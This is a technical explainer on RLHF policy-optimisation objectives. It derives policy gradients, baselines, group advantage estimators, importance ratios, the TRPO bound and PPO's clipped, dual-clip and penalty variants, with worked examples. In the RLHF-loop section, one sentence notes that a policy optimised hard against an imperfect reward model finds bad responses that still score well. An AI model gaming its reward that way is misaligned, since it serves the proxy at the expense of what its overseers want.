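# Surrogate objectives for policy optimisation in RLHF: PPO's clip, losses on log-probability ratios, and their gradients

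## Policy gradients, probability ratios and trust regions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own output. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with the second model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, here a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities.

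Policy optimisation aims to raise expected reward. Tracking expected reward directly would require generating new text after every small change to the model, which is slow. Practitioners therefore sample a batch of responses, score it, and optimise a *surrogate objective*, a function of the sampled data that can stand in for expected reward while the model stays close to the version that generated the batch. The best-known surrogate comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train the early RLHF models. Like PPO, most alternatives use an estimate of how good a token or response was and the ratio (or log-ratio) of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one.

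### The RLHF loop

Most later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split the rankings into pairs to train a reward model $R$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to prompt $x$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. The zero point of the scores is arbitrary because the loss depends only on their differences.

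Reinforcement learning comes last. The training loop draws a prompt, the model samples a response, the reward model gives the complete response one score, and the episode ends. From that score OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

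Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what labellers want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will find bad responses that score well. The objective for the released InstructGPT models had one more term, which rewarded the model for still predicting its pretraining text. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with this learned reward, to those of plain GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons.

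Since about 2024, a large share of reinforcement learning on language models has used *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic checker rather than a model of human preferences. The checker might give 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The policy-gradient mathematics is the same, but the distribution of rewards changes, and often the KL penalty does too. Lambert (2026) reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many training codebases for reasoning models turn this penalty off.

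The training loop uses three copies of the language model. The *trainer policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the copy that gradient steps update. The *sampler policy* $\mu$, which the PPO literature calls the "old" policy, generated the batch. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. The sampler and reference are easy to confuse because, as Lambert warns, PPO code and commentary sometimes use "reference" for the sampler's stored probabilities. The KL penalty towards $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ limits the trainer's total drift over the whole training run, while the comparison with $\mu$ measures how far it has moved since the last batch was collected.

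### The policy gradient and its baseline

Leave the prompt implicit and fold the KL penalty into $R$. Expected reward is then a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability, and its gradient is

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The middle step is the chain rule, $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. It turns a sum over a set of texts too large to enumerate into an average, which a few samples can estimate. Because the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is a sum over tokens, and the gradient splits into one term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ per token, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response tokens before position $t$.

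As it stands the estimator is very noisy. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 7 and 9. Both rewards are positive, so the update raises the probability of both, and the preference between them survives only as a small difference between two large pushes. Subtracting a *baseline* $b$ from the reward removes most of the noise and leaves the expected gradient alone, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

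Probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so they cannot all rise together, and a constant reward gives an expected gradient of zero. With a baseline of $b=8$, the two responses get weights of −1 and +1. The same identity means the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter, because a baseline that shifts with the scores cancels any constant added to them. It also justifies including the KL penalty in $R$ and treating it as fixed when differentiating. The penalty depends on $\theta$, but differentiating it adds only $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero.

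The proof needs $b$ to be independent of the sampled response. It may depend on the prompt, or in the per-token version on the prefix $s_t$. Reward minus baseline is an estimate of the *advantage* $A$, how much better the token or response did than expected, and the policy gradient takes the form that everything below builds on:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

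### Where advantages come from

PPO traditionally uses a *critic*, another neural network that makes a prediction $V(s_t)$, at every token, of the reward still to come. If $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$ (usually just the KL penalty, with the response's score added at the last token), then $\delta_t=R_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ measures how much the predicted total reward rose when the model chose that token. Generalized advantage estimation, the standard way to turn these differences into advantages, sums them from token $t$ onwards with decaying weights: $A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\delta_{t+l}$. At $\lambda=0$ the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which has low variance but inherits the critic's errors. At $\lambda=1$ the sum telescopes to the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models. OpenAI initialised InstructGPT's critic from the reward model. A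 critic is another large network to store and train, and its predictions are often poor.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt removes the need for a critic, since the responses can serve as baselines for one another. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied the *leave-one-out* baseline, which it credits to Kool and colleagues (2019), to RLHF. Each response's baseline is the mean reward of the other responses to its prompt. That mean does not involve the response being evaluated, so the zero-expectation proof applies unchanged. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and later used it for its R1 reasoning model. A variant called Dr. GRPO keeps the subtraction and drops the division. All three methods compute one advantage per response and apply it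 to every token.

A checker marks one of four responses to a mathematics problem correct (reward 1) and the other three incorrect (reward 0), which gives the following advantages.

| Estimator | Correct response | Each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out mean | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| Group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The values in the leave-one-out row are exactly 4/3 times those in the group-mean row. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the general factor, which is $G/(G-1)$ for $G$ responses. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition of the proof, but this only shrinks the gradient estimate by a constant factor, and a slightly larger learning rate corrects for that.

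Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of prompts, because the divisor varies from prompt to prompt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper that proposed Dr. GRPO, objected that questions which are nearly always right or nearly always wrong have small standard deviations and so get extra weight. With checker rewards, if $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the standard deviation is $\sigma_G=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for the prompt is then $\sigma_G$ times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma_G^2$. In a group of 16, a question with one correct response therefore has 23% of the weight of an evenly split question under Dr. GRPO, and 48% under GRPO. The lopsided question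 gets extra weight relative to the plain policy gradient, but still counts for less than the balanced one.

Whether this is a defect is debatable. *Reinforcement Learning* adds that dividing by a tiny standard deviation can make gradients unstable. Lambert, however, suggests that a hard question on which only one sample succeeds may be especially worth learning from, and that removing the division reduces that question's weight.

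The choice of advantage estimator does not determine which surrogate to use. *OR Else* (2026), which works with reward-model scores, treats the estimator and the policy loss as separable design choices, and GRPO combines a group-relative estimator with PPO's clipped loss. From here on, we treat $A$ as a precomputed number.

### Reusing old samples: the ratio

The policy gradient is an average over responses from $\pi_\theta$. After one gradient step the trainer has changed and the batch, strictly speaking, comes from the wrong distribution. Importance sampling repairs the average by reweighting. For a single token in a given context,

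$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}[A_t]=\sum_{y_t}\mu(y_t\mid s_t)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\,A_t=\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\mu}[r_t A_t],\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The *probability ratio* $r_t$ is 1 when the trainer and sampler give the token the same probability, and 2 when the trainer gives it twice the sampler's probability. Software stores log-probabilities, so it computes the *log-ratio* $\log r_t$ by subtraction and exponentiates it to get $r_t$.

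The expression $r_tA_t$, averaged over the batch, is the basic surrogate objective. The sampler's probability is a stored constant, so only the numerator has a gradient, and the chain rule from before gives

$$\nabla(r_tA_t)=A_t\,\frac{\nabla\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}=r_t\,A_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

At $r_t=1$ this is exactly the policy-gradient term $A_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, so the first step on the surrogate after sampling is a policy-gradient step. The two gradients differ once $r_t$ moves away from 1.

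This correction is deliberately incomplete. The ratio $r_t$ reweights the choice of token $t$ but not the prefix, which also came from the sampler. Correcting for the prefix as well means multiplying the ratios of all the earlier tokens, and that product can become very large. For example, 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a product of about 21,000. Per-token surrogates omit the prefix correction to avoid the high variance of these products, which introduces some bias that trust-region theory quantifies.

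### The performance-difference identity and the TRPO bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), worked out how far one can rely on the surrogate. They wrote for general decision problems with states $s$, actions $a$ and a discount factor $\gamma<1$ that shrinks later rewards; for a language model the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Their starting point is an identity due to Kakade and Langford (2002). Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$, and let $A_\mu(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action when $\mu$ makes all the subsequent choices. Then

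$$\eta(\pi)=\eta(\mu)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{trajectories from }\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t A_\mu(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This follows from a telescoping sum. Each advantage is, on average, the reward at that step plus the change in $\mu$'s value prediction. When the advantages are added along a trajectory, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the trajectory's return minus $\mu$'s value prediction at the start. The new policy's improvement over the old one is therefore the sum of the old policy's advantages, provided the *new* policy generates the states. This condition is a problem because there are no samples from the new policy yet.

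The surrogate drops the proviso. It keeps the new policy's action probabilities but takes the states that the old policy visited:

$$L_\mu(\pi)=\eta(\mu)+\sum_s\rho_\mu(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)A_\mu(s,a),$$

with $\rho_\mu(s)$ the discounted frequency of visits to $s$ under $\mu$. Rewrite the inner sum as an average over $\mu$'s actions and it becomes $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[rA]$, the importance-weighted objective from above.

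At $\pi=\mu$ the surrogate and the true objective have the same value and the same gradient. An intuition for why the states can be wrong without spoiling the gradient: under $\mu$ the average advantage is zero in every state, so visiting some states a little more often gains or loses nothing to first order. An error appears only when the policy both reaches different states and acts differently in them. If each of these changes is of size $\alpha$, their product is of size $\alpha^2$. The theorem of Schulman and colleagues makes this precise, extending an earlier result of Kakade and Langford that covered only mixtures of two policies:

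$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;L_\mu(\pi)-\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,\qquad \alpha=\max_s D_{\text{TV}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the *total variation* (TV) distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions, or equivalently the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem with a 2 where the original has a 4, but the argument depends only on the TV distance being squared.

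Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\text{TV}}^2\le\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}$, implies that two distributions with a small KL divergence also have a small TV distance, so a KL penalty can replace the TV penalty. Either direction of the KL divergence works because TV is symmetric, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes when it restates the bound for whole responses with checker rewards.

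The bound's right-hand side equals $\eta(\mu)$ when $\pi=\mu$, since the penalty vanishes there. If a policy raises the right-hand side above $\eta(\mu)$, its true expected reward is at least as high as that new value. Repeatedly maximising the right-hand side therefore never makes the policy worse, assuming exact advantages.

Taken literally, though, the procedure allows only tiny changes to the policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $A_{\max}=1$, the penalty is about $39{,}600\,\alpha^2$. A shift of size $\alpha$ can raise the surrogate by at most $200\,\alpha$, because each visited state contributes at most $2\alpha$ and the visit frequencies add up to 100. The penalty therefore exceeds the largest possible gain once $\alpha$ is above about 0.005, or half a percent of probability mass in the worst state. Schulman and colleagues also observed that the theoretical penalty leads to very small steps,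 and they replaced it with a constraint, maximising $L_\mu(\pi)$ subject to a KL divergence of at most $\delta$. The set of policies that satisfy the constraint is the *trust region*. They also averaged the divergence over visited states instead of taking the maximum, which they called a heuristic. Two years later, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) supplied a bound in terms of average divergence, which gave such steps a worst-case guarantee.

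The general form of TRPO's argument carries over to language models more than its constants do. TRPO's experiments trained networks with tens of thousands of parameters on simulated robots and Atari games, where the simulator or the game supplied the reward. RLHF normally sets $\gamma=1$, which makes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ infinite and the theorem's bound vacuous; Qi and colleagues derive a replacement that uses the length of the response in place of the discount. TRPO's constrained step also needs second-order information about the policy, which is hard to obtain at the scale of a language model. PPO replaced the constraint with a clip on $r_t$, which takes less computation but, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out, does not define a formal trust region.

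There is nonetheless a direct link between ratios and total variation. Provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to every token that $\pi_\theta$ can produce,

$$D_{\text{TV}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\mu}\big[\,|r_t-1|\,\big].$$

A method that limits $|r_t-1|$ on sampled tokens therefore limits a one-sample estimate of twice the TV distance. This estimate is noisy, but it requires no extra computation.

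### Why the sampler and the trainer differ

If every batch came from the trainer's current policy and was used for only one gradient step, all ratios would be 1 and the choice among ratio-based surrogates would hardly matter. Real systems depart from this *on-policy* ideal in three ways.

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so trainers often reuse a batch for several gradient steps. Lambert describes one to four steps per batch as common practice. The probability ratios all equal 1 at the first step and spread out from the second step on.

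Reasoning models can generate 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, and in a synchronous system one slow answer leaves most of the hardware idle. Many systems now use *asynchronous generation*, which runs generation and training on separate processors and fills each training batch with recently finished responses. The sampler that produced those responses may be several updates behind the trainer, and the number of updates it lags by is the *staleness* of the data.

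*Training-inference mismatch.* The software that generates text and the software that computes gradients differ in numerical routines, precision and parallel layout, so they assign somewhat different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Qi and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and found that the probability ratio was highly volatile for low-probability tokens while the TV distance stayed stable.

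Because the generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens, implementations differ in which they use in the denominator of $r_t$. Careful implementations recompute the sampling policy's log-probabilities with the training software, so that $r_t$ reflects only the change in parameters, and correct for the mismatch with a separate capped weight. Others use the generation software's probabilities directly. In that case, $r_t$ differs from 1 before the first gradient step, and any rule that uses the ratio responds partly to numerical noise.

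### Gradient weights and a running example

Every surrogate's gradient with respect to the trainer's parameters has the same structure, in which each sampled token contributes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ times a number called the token's *gradient weight* $w$. In an ascent step, a positive weight raises the token's probability and lowers the combined probability of the other tokens. A negative weight does the reverse, and a weight of zero, called a *mask*, removes the token from the update. Code usually minimises a loss equal to the negative of the objective, which flips the sign in the program but leaves the update unchanged.

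Six cases are enough to tell most losses apart. Let the sampler have given a token probability 0.4, and let the trainer's current probability be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, so that $r$ is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Let the advantage be +1 or −1. For methods with a clip, let the clip range $\epsilon$ be 0.2, which places the ratios 0.5 and 1.5 outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The unclipped surrogate $rA$ has $w=rA$:

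| | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A=+1$ | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
| $A=-1$ | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

At $r=0.5$ with $A=+1$, a good token has become half as likely as when the model sampled it, because tokens share parameters and updates for other tokens change its probability too. The update should raise that probability again, but its weight is only half of what it was at the start. For $A=-1$ the dependence on $r$ is benign, because the downward push weakens as the bad token becomes rarer. At $r=1.5$ with $A=+1$ the dependence is a problem, because the more training has raised the token's probability, the harder the next step pushes it up. The only limit is that the probability cannot exceed 1, which it reaches here at $r=2.5$. A token that the sampler gave probability 0.01 could reach $r=100$. PPO's clip sets the weight in that corner of the table to zero.

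## PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the reliability of TRPO from ordinary gradient ascent, with several gradient steps on every batch. Taking several steps on the plain policy-gradient loss, they reported, often led to destructively large updates. They changed the surrogate instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

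The clip function leaves $r_t$ unchanged between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer endpoint. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" suggests a *clip range* of $\epsilon=0.2$.

The trainer splits each batch into minibatches and makes several passes over them, taking a gradient step on each minibatch while the advantages stay fixed. It then copies its parameters to the sampler, which returns every ratio to 1. PPO implementations usually add a term for the critic's prediction error, and sometimes a bonus for entropy (how spread out the policy's distribution is), but neither changes the policy term above.

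### The clip and the min

The clipped term $\operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t$ would not work alone, because it is flat outside the interval, so a token whose ratio has left the interval in either direction gets no gradient. When the good token in the running example falls from probability 0.4 to 0.2, its ratio is 0.5 but the clipped ratio stays at 0.8, so no gradient pushes the probability back up. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots with the clipped term alone, without the min, using the simulator's reward. It failed on every task they tried.

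The min fixes this by selecting the smaller of the two terms. For the good token at $r=0.5$, the unclipped term is 0.5 and the clipped term is 0.8, so the min selects the unclipped term, which still has a gradient. If the same token had risen to $r=1.5$, the unclipped term would be 1.5 and the clipped term 1.2, so the min would select the clipped term, which is constant and has no gradient.

For a general token, start with $A_t>0$. The clipped ratio is larger than $r_t$ below the interval and smaller above it, so the min only ever selects the clipped term above the interval. For $A_t<0$, multiplying by a negative number reverses the order and the min selects the clipped term only below the interval. Each token's contribution therefore simplifies to

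$$L_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t & A_t>0\\[2pt]\max(r_t,\,1-\epsilon)\,A_t & A_t<0.\end{cases}$$

Only one end of the interval matters for any given token: the upper end for good tokens and the lower end for bad ones. (This is why some later methods can set the two ends separately.)

The min can only lower a token's contribution, so $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound on that surrogate. $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ isn't a bound on expected reward, because it has no equivalent of the penalty in TRPO's theorem.

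### Which tokens get a gradient

Where the min selects the unclipped term, the gradient is the one derived earlier, $r_tA_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$. Where it selects the clipped term, the contribution is a constant and the gradient is zero. The gradient weight $w$ is therefore:

| | $r<1-\epsilon$ | $1-\epsilon\le r\le 1+\epsilon$ | $r>1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A>0$ | $rA$ | $rA$ | 0 |
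| $A<0$ | 0 | $rA$ | $rA$ |

The six standard cases, with $\epsilon=0.2$, come out as follows.

| $A$ | $r$ | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 | **+0.5** |
| +1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | **+1** |
| +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +1.2 | **0** |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | **0** |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | **−1** |
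| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | **−1.5** |

The clip masks a token when the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above the interval, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below it. Since a positive advantage pushes the ratio up and a negative one pushes it down, PPO masks exactly those updates that would move an out-of-range ratio further from 1. An update that moves the ratio back towards 1 keeps its full importance-weighted gradient.

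That strength varies widely because $w$ is proportional to $r$. A good token that has fallen to a tenth of its sampling probability is pushed back up only weakly, with a weight of 0.1, while a bad token that has become ten times as likely gets a weight of −10.

The mask also takes effect abruptly. For a token with $A=+1$, the weight is nearly 1.2 just below $r=1.2$ and 0 just above it. Because the interval limits relative change, a token that the sampler gave probability 0.4 can rise to 0.48 before the mask applies, while a token at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. The section on DPPO covers this bias against rare tokens.

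### The first step and the clip fraction

The first step on a fresh batch is an ordinary policy-gradient step, since ratios of 1 lie well inside the interval. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the size of this step therefore depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, and that the clip doesn't prevent the step from moving ratios far outside the interval. The clip can only take effect from the second step on, by removing gradients. It therefore has no effect if a system takes a single step per batch and computes its ratios with the training software.

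The *clip fraction* measures how often the clip comes into play during training. It can be computed as the share of tokens with $|r_t-1|>\epsilon$ or as the share of tokens that the clip masks. In the table of six cases above, four ratios are out of range but the clip masks only two of them, so it is worth checking which version a codebase reports.

When ratios are computed in the training software, the clip fraction should be zero at the first step and then grow as the trainer's policy changes. A non-zero value at the first step points to training-inference mismatch rather than learning. If the fraction stays near zero throughout, a small change to $\epsilon$ can hardly matter because it affects few tokens. If the fraction is high, the trainer is discarding much of its data by the later steps. The clip fraction doesn't measure how far the policy has moved, since it counts a ratio of 1.21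 the same as a ratio of 40.

### Masked tokens can keep moving

A masked token's probability can still change, because updates from other tokens change the shared parameters. Suppose the same word appears in similar contexts in two responses, with a positive advantage in both. In the first, its ratio has reached 1.3 and the clip masks it. In the second, its ratio is 1.1 and it still gets a positive weight. Raising its probability in the second context will probably raise it in the first as well.

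Wang and colleagues gave a simple condition for this. A gradient step of size $\beta$ in the direction $g$ changes $r_t$ by about $\beta\,\langle g,\nabla r_t\rangle$, where the brackets denote the inner product. If $\langle g,\nabla r_t\rangle A_t>0$ for a masked token, a small enough step moves its ratio further outside the clipping range, even though the token contributed nothing to $g$. They found this condition held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. Momentum adds to the problem because the optimiser keeps applying a fraction of earlier gradients, including those from before the mask took effect.

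The clipped objective does provide some restoring force across the batch as a whole. It caps the gain from each token but not the loss, so an update that overshoots can lower the average. Schulman and colleagues evaluated the clipped surrogate along the direction of PPO's first update on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found that it peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the sampler. This force comes only from tokens whose ratios have moved the wrong way for their advantages, and none of it acts on a masked token individually.

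*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* proposes a "rollback" variant that replaces the flat part of the objective with a line of slope $-\alpha$ in the ratio, so the masked tokens get $w=-\alpha rA$ instead of zero. With $\alpha=0.3$, the value used on most of the robot tasks, the good token at $r=1.5$ gets −0.45 and the bad token at $r=0.5$ gets +0.15, which moves both ratios back towards 1.

The sampled token's ratio can stay within the interval while the rest of the distribution changes substantially. Suppose the sampler gives three tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first one is sampled, and training changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but the total variation distance is 0.3. The KL divergence from sampler to trainer is infinite, because the trainer gives zero probability to a token that the sampler gives probability 0.3. Wang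 and colleagues prove more generally that, with three or more possible actions, bounding the ratio of the sampled action places no bound on the KL divergence. Averaging the ratios over many samples would reveal the shift, but a language model rarely visits the same prefix often enough to do this.

### Dual-clip PPO

When the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, the gradient weight $rA$ has no limit. If the sampler gave a token probability 0.001 and the trainer now gives it 0.05, then $r=50$. With $A=-1$, this token weighs as much in the update as fifty tokens with $r=1$ and the same advantage. The large weight is correct for importance sampling because it compensates for how rarely the sampler produces the token, but with only a few samples it makes the gradient extremely noisy.

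Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this at Tencent. They trained an agent to play one-on-one matches of the video game *Honor of Kings*, with rewards from the game, on 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics processors. In a system of that size the training data comes from many versions of the policy, some of them quite different from the current one, so ratios can be huge. For negative advantages they put a floor under the objective:

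$$\max\Big(\min\big(r_tA_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\big),\;c\,A_t\Big),\qquad c>1.$$

With $c=3$ and $A=-1$, dual clip keeps the objective from falling below −3. Nothing changes up to $r=3$. Beyond it the objective is constant, so the weight drops to zero rather than staying at −3. Dual clip therefore bounds the weight by discarding the token's update. This reduces variance, but it also loses a correction that would have lowered the probability of a bad token that had become far too likely.

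The resulting agent beat top professional players, but dual clip was one of several new components, so the wins are only weak evidence that dual clip helped. A follow-up on the full team game, *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), keeps the same objective and describes it as a version of PPO optimised for off-policy data.

### PPO-penalty

Schulman and colleagues also tested a second way of keeping the trainer close to the sampler, now usually called *PPO-penalty*. It leaves the ratio unclipped and subtracts a KL term:

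$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[r_tA_t-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\big].$$

This term measures distance from the sampler, whereas the KL penalty in the RLHF reward measures distance from the reference policy. Its gradient pushes the *logit* of each token $a$ in the vocabulary, the raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability, by $\beta\,(\mu(a\mid s_t)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t))$. This raises every token that has become less likely than under the sampler and lowers every token that has become more likely, in proportion to the change. Unlike the clip, the penalty always pulls the policy back towards the sampler, and it acts on tokens that were never sampled. In the three-token example above, it would push the third token up and the second one down.

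Choosing $\beta$ is difficult because a value that suits one task may be wrong for another, or for a later stage of the same task. The adaptive version sets a target KL divergence and measures the divergence after each policy update. It halves $\beta$ if the measured divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles $\beta$ if it is more than 1.5 times the target.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared surrogate objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with one million time steps of training per run and three random seeds per task. The simulator supplied the reward. The paper scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged them over the 21 runs for each objective.

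| Constraint | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clip | $\epsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The evidence for using some constraint looks strong, although the negative score in the first row is due to one task (HalfCheetah, a running robot). The evidence for the clip over the penalty is weaker. The best clip setting scores 0.08 higher than the best penalty setting, but the three clip settings differ by up to 0.12, and the clip with $\epsilon=0.3$ scores below the best penalty of each kind. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also reports that clipping the log-ratio instead of the ratio was no better.

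Later results were mixed too. Wang and colleagues compared adaptive PPO-penalty with clipped PPO on six robot tasks, using ten seeds per task. Adaptive PPO-penalty scored higher on three of them (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), but on Humanoid, the most complex of the six, it scored 3,612 against clipped PPO's 6,621.

### Early tests of PPO's trust region

Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested whether PPO's clipped objective keeps the policy being trained close to the one that generated the samples, and whether PPO's good results came from the clip. All of them used simulated control tasks or Atari games with built-in rewards, not learned reward models or answer checkers.

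Both studies found that ratios leave the interval. Engstrom and colleagues tracked the largest ratio in each batch while training PPO on Humanoid, and it was consistently above $1+\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues found maximum ratios above 4 on all their robot tasks with $\epsilon=0.2$. A maximum over a thousand or more samples could reflect a few outliers, but Wang and colleagues also measured the share of ratios outside the interval at the end of each round of updates (the broader form of the clip fraction). This share exceeded 30% on Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d.

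PPO does better on mean KL divergence between successive policies, which Engstrom and colleagues found stayed below the 0.07 limit they used for TRPO. However, Wang and colleagues found that the maximum KL divergence over visited states kept growing during training. Both can be true because a policy can stay close to its predecessor in most states while moving far from it in a few. TRPO also allows this because it constrains the average KL divergence.

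Engstrom and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's PPO code contained nine changes, besides the clip, that the TRPO baselines lacked, including reward scaling, a declining learning rate and a special initialisation of the network. This made it harder to tell why PPO had outperformed TRPO in the original paper, which people generally credited to the clip. They trained at least 80 agents for each combination of algorithm and task. In their table of average rewards, "bare" means without the nine changes.

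| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Bare PPO | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without the clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with PPO's changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| Bare TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the code-level changes to TRPO raised its reward on all three tasks, and on Humanoid its reward exceeded PPO's. PPO without the clip roughly matched full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, but its reward on Walker2d was lower by more than the confidence intervals can explain. The paper concludes that the clip often matters no more than the code-level changes.

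Wang and colleagues disagreed with an earlier version of this argument. When they widened the clip range to 0.6 or removed the clip, ratios and KL divergences grew much larger and training failed on every task. This result agrees better with the score of −0.39 in the original PPO comparison than with the table above.

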